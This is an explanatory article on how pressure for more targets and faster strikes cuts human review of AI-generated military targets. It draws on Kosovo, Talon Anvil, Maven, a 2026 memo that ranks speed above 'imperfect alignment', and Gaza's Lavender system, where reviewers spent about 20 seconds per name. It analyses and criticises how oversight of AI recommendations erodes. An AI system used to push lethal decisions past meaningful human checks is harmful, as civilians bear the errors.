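# How demands for more targets and faster strikes shorten human review in AI-assisted targeting

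## What happens between finding a target and striking it?

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack and match a weapon, or some other action, to each target. Analysts gather intelligence, other staff check it against the commander's aims and the law, specialists forecast the harm to civilians, and an authorized person approves the strike. Militaries now use software for part of this work. It proposes targets far faster than analysts could, but a person still approves each strike. It is unclear how much thought that person can give each target once commanders ask for more targets per day.

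Operational tempo is officers' term for the pace at which a force plans and carries out its operations. Throughput is the number of targets that pass a given stage in an hour or a day.

### One target, from detection to strike

Two public manuals describe the stages in detail: the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which American forces follow, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). In practice, staffs run some stages in parallel and return to earlier ones when something changes. A hypothetical target would be a warehouse at the edge of a town where an enemy may be storing rockets.

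First, someone has to notice the target. Drones and satellites collect far more pictures than analysts can look at. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS on the American military's main targeting software. Computer-vision models now do the first pass, finding vehicles or buildings in live video and drawing a yellow box around them on the user's screen. Producing candidate targets from intelligence data, whether analysts or software do it, is called target generation.

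The next step is identification. A box marks a truck outside the warehouse, but an analyst still has to establish whose truck it is and what it carries. NATO calls this positive identification and asks for "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective, in both function and location. Software helps by putting video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, and people are supposed to confirm or correct its labels.

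Target developers then open an electronic folder on the warehouse. They record what the building does, how the enemy's rocket units depend on it and which part of it a strike would have to hit. Much of this work used to be finding and copying information. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, the programme behind the software, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are his recollection, not a measurement. Gathering data is the part of the job that software has taken over most fully.

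Verification then takes two forms, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies give a second opinion on what the building is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and divert effort from the targets where a mistake is most likely. The commander does not have to accept the agencies' opinion. Validation applies more widely. A board checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. NATO's board, on which operations, intelligence and legal staff support the commander, also assesses how credible the sources are.

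In the American process, a subordinate command can nominate the warehouse after the board has validated it. Nominating it means putting it forward for approval in a set period, such as one day's air operations.

Specialists called weaponeers work out which munition, and how many, would produce the effect the commander wants. Certified analysts prepare the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the strike would cause. The two jobs are linked because a smaller bomb or a different hour can lower the estimate. Computer models have long predicted what a given weapon does to a given structure. According to CSIS, Maven Smart System adds a ranking of the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical system that attaches a collateral damage estimate to every entry in a ranked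 target list and recalculates when the target prepares to move. In this example, an analyst, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh a larger blast against the chance that the target escapes.

NATO expects legal advisers to take part from the discovery of a target through to the strike, and to ask for more intelligence when they need it. The commander is responsible for the decision. NATO describes its estimation method as an aid to the commander's judgement, so the estimate alone doesn't settle the matter.

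Approval is the decision by an authorised person that the force may strike a nominated target. For planned targets, the American commander normally decides on a whole prioritised list and can accept, reject or change it. One signature may therefore cover many targets, and how closely the commander has looked at any one of them depends on the staff's work. Cases with high expected civilian harm go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. At this stage, Maven Smart System carries the strike request through the chain of command, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024).

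Planners then assign aircraft or guns to the warehouse and issue orders, and the assigned unit makes its own detailed plan. Those who carry out the strike must still call it off if they learn that the building is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage.

### Prepared targets and targets found minutes ago

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which staff research and approve a target in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that a force finds or confirms during operations, when there is little time to decide. The two differ in how much time is available. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. For example, planners may prepare for weeks to strike a mobile launcher,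 and a building can become a target in an afternoon.

Suppose a launcher drives out of the warehouse. Staff now work through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The fourth step includes validation, the check against the rules of engagement, the collateral damage estimate, the choice of weapon and the approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that these many requirements can make the step slow, yet the time available depends on how long the launcher stays in view. Where one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the Joint Chiefs allow for "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

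They apply the same general standard of diligence to both kinds of target, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it. The intelligence must be sufficient for the operational and legal requirements, which leaves a good deal to judgement under pressure. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual shared by the American services, contains more detailed procedures. The services restrict its distribution, so outsiders cannot compare them with practice.

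Target folders prepared in advance can go out of date. If analysts finish a folder on a warehouse in spring, a furniture dealer may have rented the building by autumn. American doctrine therefore calls for checking during operations whether planned targets still matter and are still where the folder places them. Without that check, a target reviewed for many hours can be less safe to strike than one that an analyst has watched for twenty minutes.

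### Software that recommends, people who check

An AI decision support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Examples include Maven Smart System and two systems Israel used in Gaza, Lavender and the Gospel. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that leaving formal authority with a person is less reassuring than it looks, because the system has already shaped the options by the time anyone decides.

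The person who checks a machine's recommendation can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a recommendation without enough checking, even against other evidence. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, considers it the chief risk of military AI and argues that putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. She does not conclude that people should do more by hand. She points out that Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles it better than they do. The comparison has limits, since a bad launch is obvious within seconds but the mistaken choice of a building to strike may never be discovered.

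Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount a recommendation because it comes from a machine. A reviewer with this tendency rejects sound targets or repeats work the software has done well, and the queue grows.

The initial length of the review queue depends partly on a setting called the threshold. Many AI targeting systems give each candidate a score, and a candidate counts as a target if its score is above the threshold. For example, software might score 10,000 vehicles by their likeness to a rocket launcher. With the threshold at 90 out of 100, it might return 200 vehicles, of which 180 are launchers. With the threshold at 70, it might return 1,000, of which 500 are launchers. Lowering the threshold finds 320 more launchers, but it also gives reviewers five times as many candidates to check and 500 mistakes to catch instead of 20.

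### Four counts that do not mix

News reports often use the one word "targets" for numbers taken at different stages. At least four counts are in circulation.

| Count | What has happened to each target in it |
|---|---|
| Generated | Analysts or software have produced it as a candidate. Perhaps nobody has checked it. |
| Nominated | A command has put it forward for approval. |
| Approved | An authorised person has decided that the force may strike it. |
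| Struck | A unit has attacked it, once or several times. |

The number of targets on a list can differ widely from the number struck. A draft American list may hold more targets than the force has aircraft or munitions for, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. Crews don't strike every target above the line that day, and they strike others that were never on the list because they turned up that morning. The terminology can also cause confusion, because the Joint Chiefs use "target development nomination" for an entity at the very start of the process, well before validation.

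Two published figures about Maven Smart System count different things. CSIS writes that the software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, while Probasco reports an army goal of 1,000 decisions in one hour. Those decisions cover "choosing and dismissing targets", so a thousand of them could end in very few strikes, and the goal doesn't mean striking 24 times faster. A total also doesn't show a rate. If analysts built up a bank of 10,000 candidates over five years, its size doesn't show how many candidates they can check tomorrow.

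### The arithmetic of review time

Review time is the working time that people spend checking one target before its approval. Its average follows from a division:

average review time per target = reviewers' total working time ÷ number of targets

The average review time per target is the reviewers' total hours divided by the number of targets. If the number of targets rises tenfold and the hours stay the same, the average falls to a tenth, regardless of the army, the software or anyone's intentions.

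Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, which gives 240 person-hours a day. With 100 targets a day, each target gets 144 minutes of review. With 1,000 it gets 14.4 minutes, and with 5,000 it gets less than three. To keep 144 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, the command would need 200 reviewers.

Even these figures overstate how long each person spends reviewing a target. They don't subtract time for meals and handovers, and they combine the minutes of everyone involved. If an analyst, a collateral damage specialist, a lawyer and a commander must each look at the target, 14.4 minutes comes to an average of 3.6 minutes each. The calculation must also count rejected candidates, since reviewing them took time. Dividing the hours by strikes alone makes the average too high. The hours must also include any earlier review of the same targets. A force that opens a war with targets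 from old folders is relying on review its staff did months or years before, so dividing that day's hours by that day's strikes would make the review look shorter than it was.

Software that gathers the evidence could leave reviewers more time for analysis even when they have less time per target. On Cukor's figures, only 3 percent of the old 144 minutes, a little over four minutes, went on analysis. If software did all the gathering, a reviewer with 14.4 minutes per target would have more than three times as long to think as before. At 5,000 targets a day, however, even that reviewer would have less than three minutes, which is worse than under the old system. The comparison also assumes that gathering evidence contributes nothing to checking it, which is doubtful, because an analyst who assembles a file by hand has a chance to notice what is missing.

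The 2.9-minute average also does not reflect triage, since a sensible staff would spend more time on difficult targets and less on the rest. Suppose the 20 reviewers pick out 50 difficult cases from the 5,000 and spend four hours on each. That uses 200 of their 240 hours and leaves about 29 seconds for each of the other 4,950 targets. This may be the best use of the time, and the American advice to reserve vetting for high-risk targets rests on the same reasoning, but it works only if the targets are sorted correctly. If a family home enters the queue with the label of an ordinary weapons store, a reviewer has only those 29 seconds to notice the mistake.

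## Why do commanders ask for more targets, faster?

The number of targets a reviewer gets each day depends on how many the commander wants. Commanders have several reasons to want more targets and faster strikes, all of which predate AI. An air force can run out of prepared targets before the enemy gives in. Some targets stay in view for only a few minutes. Governments want results they can show the public, and officers fear that the enemy will decide faster than they do. Superiors may also judge staff by how many targets they produce.

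### Kosovo, 1999: the list runs out

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. The alliance first attacked fixed targets that its planners had chosen in advance, and it hit 53 of them on the first day, according to Human Rights Watch. NATO had hoped that Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, would give in quickly. After a few nights it was clear that he wouldn't, and planners began to look for more targets. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, reportedly pressed them to come up with 2,000.

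NATO attacked a little over 900 targets in 78 days. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, gave that figure to a House committee in July 1999, and the transcript accompanies *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), by George Tenet, then director of the CIA. The goal of 2,000 was more than twice that number. Planners need alternatives when cloud covers a target, and the weather allowed unimpeded strikes on only 24 of the 78 days. But every candidate takes up analysts' time, even if no one bombs it.

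Political pressure added to the demand for targets. According to a chapter of *Winning Ugly*, a Brookings history of the war (2016), by late April NATO had neither stopped the atrocities nor persuaded the public that it was committed to winning. At a summit that month, its leaders agreed that they had to win and authorised more aircraft. Extra aircraft raise the demand for targets even if nobody asks for more, because planners have to assign the crews targets each day.

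### The Chinese embassy

On May 7 an American B-2 bomber dropped three satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Three Chinese journalists died, according to HeraldNet's *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*, though another count is four dead. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about 300 metres away. Many people in China believe the attack was deliberate. Steven Lee Myers of the New York Times investigated and found no evidence of that, according to FAIR, an American media watchdog.

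The mistake began in March, when the military command told the CIA that it was looking for targets. The CIA normally advised on what kinds of target mattered, but this time it assembled a complete nomination, with coordinates, by itself. The procurement agency was the only target it nominated in the war, and the division that proposed it had no particular expertise in targeting or in Yugoslavia.

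An intelligence officer had the agency's street address and three maps, none of which showed the building. The officer estimated its position with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate location. The nomination went through three review meetings at the CIA, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. Military reviewers then compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target, a check that Tenet called circular. They also looked for embassies and other protected sites nearby and found none, because the databases still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address four miles away.

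Officials and later writers disagree about how much the pressure mattered. In a message to his staff a week after the bombing, Tenet refused to "hide behind excuses such as stretched resources or time pressures" (CIA, 1999). When a member of Congress asked at the hearing whether there had been pressure, or repeated requests, to nominate more targets, Hamre answered "Yes". At least one later history of the air war attributes the error in considerable part to the push for 2,000 targets.

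The testimony suggests that the demand for targets explains why an inexperienced office nominated a building better than it explains why the reviewers missed the mistake. The CIA worked up the target in mid-April, about three weeks before the strike, so nobody had to approve it in minutes. Another week of checking the same databases would have produced the same answer. Asking one of the American officials who had visited the embassy could have stopped the strike, but nobody consulted them.

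More time might have helped at one point. An intelligence officer with no part in the targeting remembered that the procurement agency was a block away from the marked building. He telephoned the task force in Naples on May 4 and that evening found information that tended to confirm his doubt, but he left for training before he could pass it on. When he came back on May 7, he learned that the strike was due that night. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the bomber was on its way.

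Demand had also weakened the review years earlier. Tenet told the committee that the agencies had for too long diverted people and attention from maintaining databases to supporting current operations. The reviewers in 1999 relied on records that their colleagues had been too busy to update. The mistake ultimately slowed the campaign, because political leaders then halted strikes on Belgrade for two weeks.

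### Talon Anvil

A secret American strike cell called Talon Anvil directed air attacks on the Islamic State in Syria from 2014 to 2019, starting three years before Project Maven. The New York Times revealed the cell in December 2021. Stars and Stripes (2021), drawing on that investigation, reported that the cell launched thousands of bombs and missiles and worked around the clock, at times with fewer than 20 people. It had three shifts, so at those times each shift averaged at most six or seven people.

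They sorted through drone footage and reports from Kurdish and Syrian allies. According to The Week, the highest-ranking enlisted member on duty from Delta Force, an army special operations unit, had the authority to order a strike. That person was often a sergeant. The same small group could therefore find a target, judge it and order the attack. This arrangement saves the time a request takes to go up the chain of command, but it also removes the people further up who might have questioned the strike.

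People who worked with the cell told The New York Times that it often sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. The newspaper found that this happened "in the rush to destroy enemies" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). *Covert US army unit tasked with fighting IS repeatedly killed civilians*, in The Times of Israel, reports that current and former officials described the civilian deaths as collateral damage. In 2019, the cell ordered a strike that killed dozens of civilians, and the military concealed it from the public.

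For Kosovo, two senior officials explained the embassy bombing in public and under questioning, but most of what is known about Talon Anvil comes from people who spoke to reporters. These sources describe haste rather than a required number of strikes. Their account is also more worrying for review, because the cell reportedly skipped checks, while the reviewers of the embassy target carried out checks that didn't work.

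### What waiting costs

Officers who ask for speed have good reasons, and some of the best come from the war in Kosovo. Yugoslav air-defence crews switched on their radars for about 20 seconds at a time and shut them down before a missile could home in on them. NATO crews circled for hours at night before being cleared to attack a tank that had already left. Unless a target was plainly military, pilots had to ask the air operations centre in Italy for permission. General Michael Short, the air commander, often made the decision himself after checking a second source, such as live drone video. Some aircraft ran low on fuel before an answer came.

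Meanwhile, Yugoslav forces were emptying villages. By the April summit, according to Brookings, they had driven the vast majority of Kosovo Albanians from their homes. Delays harmed the civilians NATO had gone to war to protect, because a vehicle that escaped when clearance came late could carry armed men to the next village.

NATO had a reason for the slow clearances, though. On April 14 American F-16s attacked a convoy near the town of Đakovica that pilots and controllers had identified as military. The attack reportedly killed more than 60 refugees. The controllers had discussed the danger to refugees at length and had used a drone to confirm the target. The attack stopped when another pilot, looking through stabilised binoculars, saw vehicles that might be civilian. It would have been worth delaying the attack for that second look. NATO then tightened its rules, which caused many of the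 delays that frustrated its crews.

How much time a reviewer has for a fleeting target follows from a subtraction:

time left for review = time the target stays in view − time to report it − time for the weapon to arrive

Suppose a rocket launcher stays in view for 30 minutes. Getting its picture and location to the right people takes 15 minutes, and a weapon takes 8 minutes to reach it, which leaves 7 minutes for review. If software cuts the reporting time to 3 minutes, the reviewer has 19 minutes. Speed elsewhere in the process can therefore allow more careful review. But if the same software finds a second launcher at the same moment, the reviewer has only nine and a half minutes for each. With three launchers, each gets a little over six minutes, less than the original seven.

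Speed can also prevent mistakes caused by old information. American planners start work on each day's air sorties 72 hours ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI could shorten this cycle while maintaining quality and human judgement. A shorter cycle would leave less time for a target folder to go out of date.

The argument is simpler for troops under fire, because enemy artillery keeps killing until someone stops it. From 2022, the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The figures don't show how many of these targets the Ukrainians approved or struck. Still, an army defending against an invasion would be right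 to want these locations sooner.

Some of Maven's builders go further and argue that AI would have saved particular people. One blamed the delay in putting AI on drone cameras for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians, all from one family, in an American strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. Another, who had seen people fire on friendly troops in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have done so. Both claims concern better recognition more than speed, and neither can be tested now. The Kabul strike also shows why officers are reluctant to wait. The officers involved mistakenly believed that the car they struck carried bombs, and if they had been right, a delay could have killed many people.

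Finally, commanders fear a faster enemy. If one side needs 5 minutes to find and hit the other's guns and the other side needs 20, the slower side loses its guns first, however careful its reviewers are. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, told Manson, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." The argument is hard to check because armies hide how quickly they decide. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, the official replied that it is very difficult to know what is in the mind of your enemy. Each side can therefore press its own staff to hurry because of a guess about how fast the other is.

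### The reviewer as a bottleneck

In 2021 an Israeli officer published *The Human-Machine Team*, a book on combining human and artificial intelligence, under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." Five sources in Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, later confirmed that the author was its commander, according to *Lavender* (2024), Transcend Media Service's reprint of an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call.

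The officer argues that people cannot process enough information in wartime. No matter how many people an army assigns to the work, he writes, "you still cannot produce enough targets per day". He calls people a bottleneck both in locating new targets and in approving them. He proposes a machine that would rate people by hundreds or thousands of features, such as frequent changes of telephone or address. It could produce tens of thousands of targets, but a person would still decide whether to attack.

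His case is strong for the first bottleneck, since no staff could read all the messages and watch all the video that an army collects. But a machine that removes the first bottleneck makes the second one worse. Suppose analysts find 50 targets a day and approvers can check 100, so finding targets is the slow step. If a machine finds 1,000 a day, the approvers can still check only 100, and 900 are left over. The army can train ten times as many approvers, discard most of the candidates, or spend a tenth of the time on each candidate. The last option requires no extra approvers, keeps every candidate, and takes effect the same day.

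Calling human approval a "bottleneck" makes speeding it up look better than it is. Speeding up the slowest machine in a factory benefits everyone because the machine's only job is to make parts, but an approver's job includes rejecting targets. If the army counts only approved targets, every rejection looks like lost output, even when it saves a family.

American officers describe a similar change in the work. One told Manson how he agreed with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus reads this as a sign that the gap between assisted and fully automated targeting is shrinking. But CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, as saying in March 2026 that people will always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. He didn't specify which processes. Reviewers may lose no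 time if he meant only gathering and sorting information, but if he also meant checking it, they lose most of the time they had for review.

### Speed becomes an official goal

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on AI strategy on January 9, 2026, that describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "imperfect alignment" presumably means AI that does not behave quite as its users intend.

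Hegseth orders the department's chief AI office to set measures of deployment velocity and operational cycle time for seven leading projects and to report on them every month. Deployment velocity is how quickly new software reaches its users. He doesn't define operational cycle time, but the term normally means how long a process takes from start to finish. One of the projects, Agent Network, covers AI for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. If the department measures that whole sequence, the time a person spends on review would count against the project. This is an inference, since the memorandum contains no rule about review time and no number of targets per day.

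Reviewers may also receive software that has been tested less, because Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. He also wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on the mission, which gives project leaders a reason to promote heavy use. The memorandum refers to classified annexes, so the public text is not the whole strategy.

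Britain has a comparable programme called ASGARD, which links the British Army's sensors, AI software and weapons so that units can find and strike targets sooner. It supports a wider aim, announced in 2024 by the head of the army, General Sir Roly Walker, to double the army's lethality by 2027 and triple it by 2030. Lethality also depends on the range, accuracy and number of weapons, so the aim doesn't translate into a number of targets per hour, but it does favour systems that shorten the time between a sighting and a strike.

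### A quota is not the only kind of pressure

The pressures to find more targets and strike faster require different things of staff, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. Critics of AI targeting sometimes overlook these differences and treat any demand for speed as a quota.

| Kind of pressure | What it asks of staff | Where there is evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Deliver a set number of targets | Kosovo, where Clark reportedly demanded 2,000. Hamre confirmed the demand for more targets but not the number. |
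| Performance measure | Meet a standard that superiors track | The Department of War's cycle-time and deployment measures, which apply to AI projects |
| Capacity goal | Be able to work at a certain speed or volume when needed | The U.S. Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour; the British Army's lethality aim |
| Informal demand | Bring more, soon, with no figure attached | The request to the CIA in 1999; Talon Anvil; testimony from Israeli officers about Gaza |

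Even the Kosovo figure may have been less strict than a quota. It isn't publicly known what Clark would have done if his staff had found only 1,500 targets. A capacity goal may never affect a real strike, because an army can train to make 1,000 decisions an hour and then fight a war that needs 50 a day. But a commander who knows what the staff can do in an exercise might come to expect it every day.

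Performance measures and informal demands can change a reviewer's behaviour without any order to review less carefully. The public record doesn't show that the American or British programmes grade individual reviewers by the number of targets they approve. But where superiors watch that number, a reviewer who rejects a doubtful target lowers it the same day, while one who approves a bad target may hear nothing about it for years. The CIA fired one official and disciplined six others over the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to HeraldNet, but in that case China knew at once that its embassy had been hit. The public learned of Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell, about two years after it stopped work.

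## How much review did machine-generated targets get in Gaza?

Israel's air force ran out of targets in Gaza during the 2014 war, as NATO had over Yugoslavia. Intelligence officers who served at the time told Abraham (2023) that it attacked 100 to 200 targets a day and after three weeks had nothing of military value left to hit. His article, *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’*, appeared in the magazines +972 and Local Call.

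In 2019 the army set up a targets directorate to keep this from happening again. Its hundreds of soldiers and analysts were meant to build a bank of targets before a war began, according to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. They used AI to analyse drone footage, intercepted messages and records of people's movements.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, later said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine generated 100 a day in the 11-day war of May 2021. The real increase was probably smaller than the 730-fold rise these figures imply. The army struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken 100 years to create at 50 a year, so Kochavi seems to have compared a slow year with days of war. He also gave no figure for how many of the generated targets anyone approved.

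Commanders called the new divisions "AI factories", the Washington Post reported in December 2024. On November 2, 2023, four weeks after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, the Israeli army issued a press release that promoted its target factory and credited its software with helping it bomb 12,000 targets. By November 10 it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021.

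### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel, Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. It combines the results of hundreds of smaller algorithms. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer told the Washington Post that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst is supposed to vet each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. Abraham's sources said that the Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected militants, including junior ones.

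Lavender identifies people as possible targets. In April 2024, +972 and Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The officers said that engineers gave the software data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which features those people shared, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a possible target. Four of the officers said the list had about 37,000 names at its longest.

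A person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender objected to its training data, which included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He didn't consider these people militants. Because Lavender learned from their data, it could give a high score to someone who communicated like a civil servant.

The army denies that it scores people in this way, but the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, the army intelligence unit whose commander wrote *The Human-Machine Team*, described something very similar in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. Using the name "Colonel Yoav", he said that a machine finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants and that his staff "rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions. The magazines obtained footage and slides of the lecture, so the scoring is better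 documented than anything the anonymous officers said about review.

"Where's Daddy?" is one of several programs that track people already on a list. An officer enters names, sometimes hundreds at once, and the software sends an alert when a tracked person appears to have entered his family's house. A targeting officer then marks the house for bombing. The officers said the army preferred to strike people at home because they were easier to find there.

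### How the checks shrank

Before the war, killing a person at home required an officer to show that the target was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and know when he was there. The staff could manage this work because the list had a few dozen senior commanders. People familiar with the target bank told the Washington Post that analysts needed at least two independent sources for each entry, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it.

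After October 7 the army decided that every member of the military wing was a target whatever his rank, according to the six officers. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, and it had not routinely tracked the junior ones. The decision created a backlog that no staff could have cleared in a few weeks, because they would have had to repeat the old procedure tens of thousands of times. The army then turned to Lavender, which officers had until then used only as an aid.

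About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without asking why the software had chosen a name or looking at the underlying intelligence.

The sample of 300 names was large enough for its purpose, since a result of 90 percent has a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points. But it measured affiliation with Hamas, and a person can be affiliated with Hamas without fighting for it. The result also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. If one name in ten was wrong throughout a list of 37,000, there were 3,700 wrong names, and the result did not show reviewers which ones they were.

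The officers said the only remaining check on a junior suspect's identity was whether he was male. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's name or voice meant the software had made a mistake. A senior officer whom the magazines call B. said he listened to the voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

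This check could not catch the mistake that B. considered the most common. A Hamas member would give his phone to his son, older brother or another man, and the software would keep treating the phone's user as the member. The new user passed the check because the voice that answered was male.

Staff cut other checks at the same time. In earlier wars they had spent a long time establishing how many people were in a house. Now, the officers said, a program made the estimate:

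expected civilians = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood's people thought to remain

A house with ten residents in a half-empty district counted as holding five people. Nobody watched the house to check, and one officer recalled bombing a building without knowing that several families were sheltering in it. The Washington Post's sources described a related shortcut for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used mobile phone signals to estimate how many people were still in a district, then divided that by its usual population. If the result was 25 percent or less, they got a green light for a building, and a commander then decided whether to bomb it. A soldier in the unit pointed out that children don't have phones and batteries run out.

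Weighing civilian harm against military advantage also became quicker. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, without judging each case separately. A reviewer with a fixed limit only has to check whether the expected number of civilian deaths exceeds it.

Location information could also be out of date, since hours could pass between an alert and a strike. In one case, staff understood that a man was at home at 8 p.m., but he and his family had moved by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside.

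The officers said the army also stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior suspects. Analysts had previously listened to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. Without that step, a reviewer who had approved the wrong man never found out, and the army had no routine way to check whether the 90 percent figure still held.

### What 20 seconds covers

The 20-second figure, the most widely repeated detail of the affair, comes from one man, B., who was estimating his own work. Other officers also said that the check was brief and covered only the target's sex, but they didn't supply the number. Later accounts have sometimes attributed the figure more widely. For example, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up from the same month, credits it to "intelligence officers".

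The 20-second figure also covers only one stage of review. B. said he spent 20 seconds "at this stage", and that permission to bomb then depended on an examination of collateral damage. Nobody has published a figure for total review time, which would include that examination, however crude it was, and whatever a commander did afterwards.

The figure still shows how much work a longer check would have taken. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 person-hours at 20 seconds each, and 37,000 person-hours at an hour each. Whether that was too much depends on the staff available. The Washington Post reported that early in the war about 300 soldiers ran the target factory around the clock, and that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take them from three minutes to five hours. If each soldier worked 12 hours a day and only checked names, the times would be as follows.

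| Time spent on each name | Person-hours for 37,000 names | Time needed by 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | About 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | Just over 10 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | About 51 days |

These soldiers had other work, so the real times would have been longer. But the army didn't need to check every name before it struck anyone. It struck about 430 targets a day in the first five weeks. Three hundred people working 12 hours a day provide 3,600 person-hours, more than eight for each target struck. Even if they had spent only a tenth of their time on checking, they could have given each struck target about 50 minutes, less whatever time they spent on candidates they rejected.

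The numbers are rough, because the 430 includes targets from old folders and probably some that troops found during the fighting, and other units may have shared the checking. But they make it hard to believe that the army had no one available to look for longer than 20 seconds. B.'s workload also suggests there was time for longer checks, since 60 names at 20 seconds each would take him 20 minutes.

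### The pressure for more names

The officers described pressure for more targets. B. said that superiors constantly demanded them and "really shouted at us", because the force went through its targets very quickly. He said that on days when too few people scored high enough to authorise a strike, the army attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined a Hamas member more broadly, the software began to return police officers and civil defence staff.

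One officer noticed that the number of attacks had fallen. He saw this as a problem and, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day. This made sense to him at the time. Looking back, he called it a serious decision of a kind that senior commanders weren't making.

A member of the targets directorate told Abraham that the staff worked quickly from a checklist and had no time to examine a target in depth. This person said staff there believed that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. That is one person's impression, and it concerns only the people who produce targets. The army has released no appraisal forms or promotion rules that would show whether superiors judged staff this way.

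### Demand and trust

The officers gave two reasons for the short checks, which press accounts tend to combine. The first was demand, as an intelligence officer who defended the practice said that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, and that a junior militant didn't justify the manpower. The second was trust in the software. B. said staff checked at first but stopped when they saw that Lavender was right most of the time. He also trusted it more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

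If demand shortened the checks, more reviewers or fewer targets would lengthen them again, but if reviewers were quick because they trusted the system, extra reviewers would approve the same names just as fast. Given the staffing figures above, trust and a belief that junior suspects weren't worth the effort explain the 20 seconds better than a shortage of reviewers does. Demand better explains the lowered thresholds and the 1,200 added names, because a system's accuracy is no reason to add more names to it.

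Each reason also made the other more persuasive. A commander who wants more targets has a motive to accept a 90 percent result as good enough, and an officer who trusts the result feels less uneasy about the pace. This fits the order of events, in which the army first widened the list, then tested the software, and then dropped the checks. B. gave both explanations in the same set of interviews, and he may not have been able to separate them.

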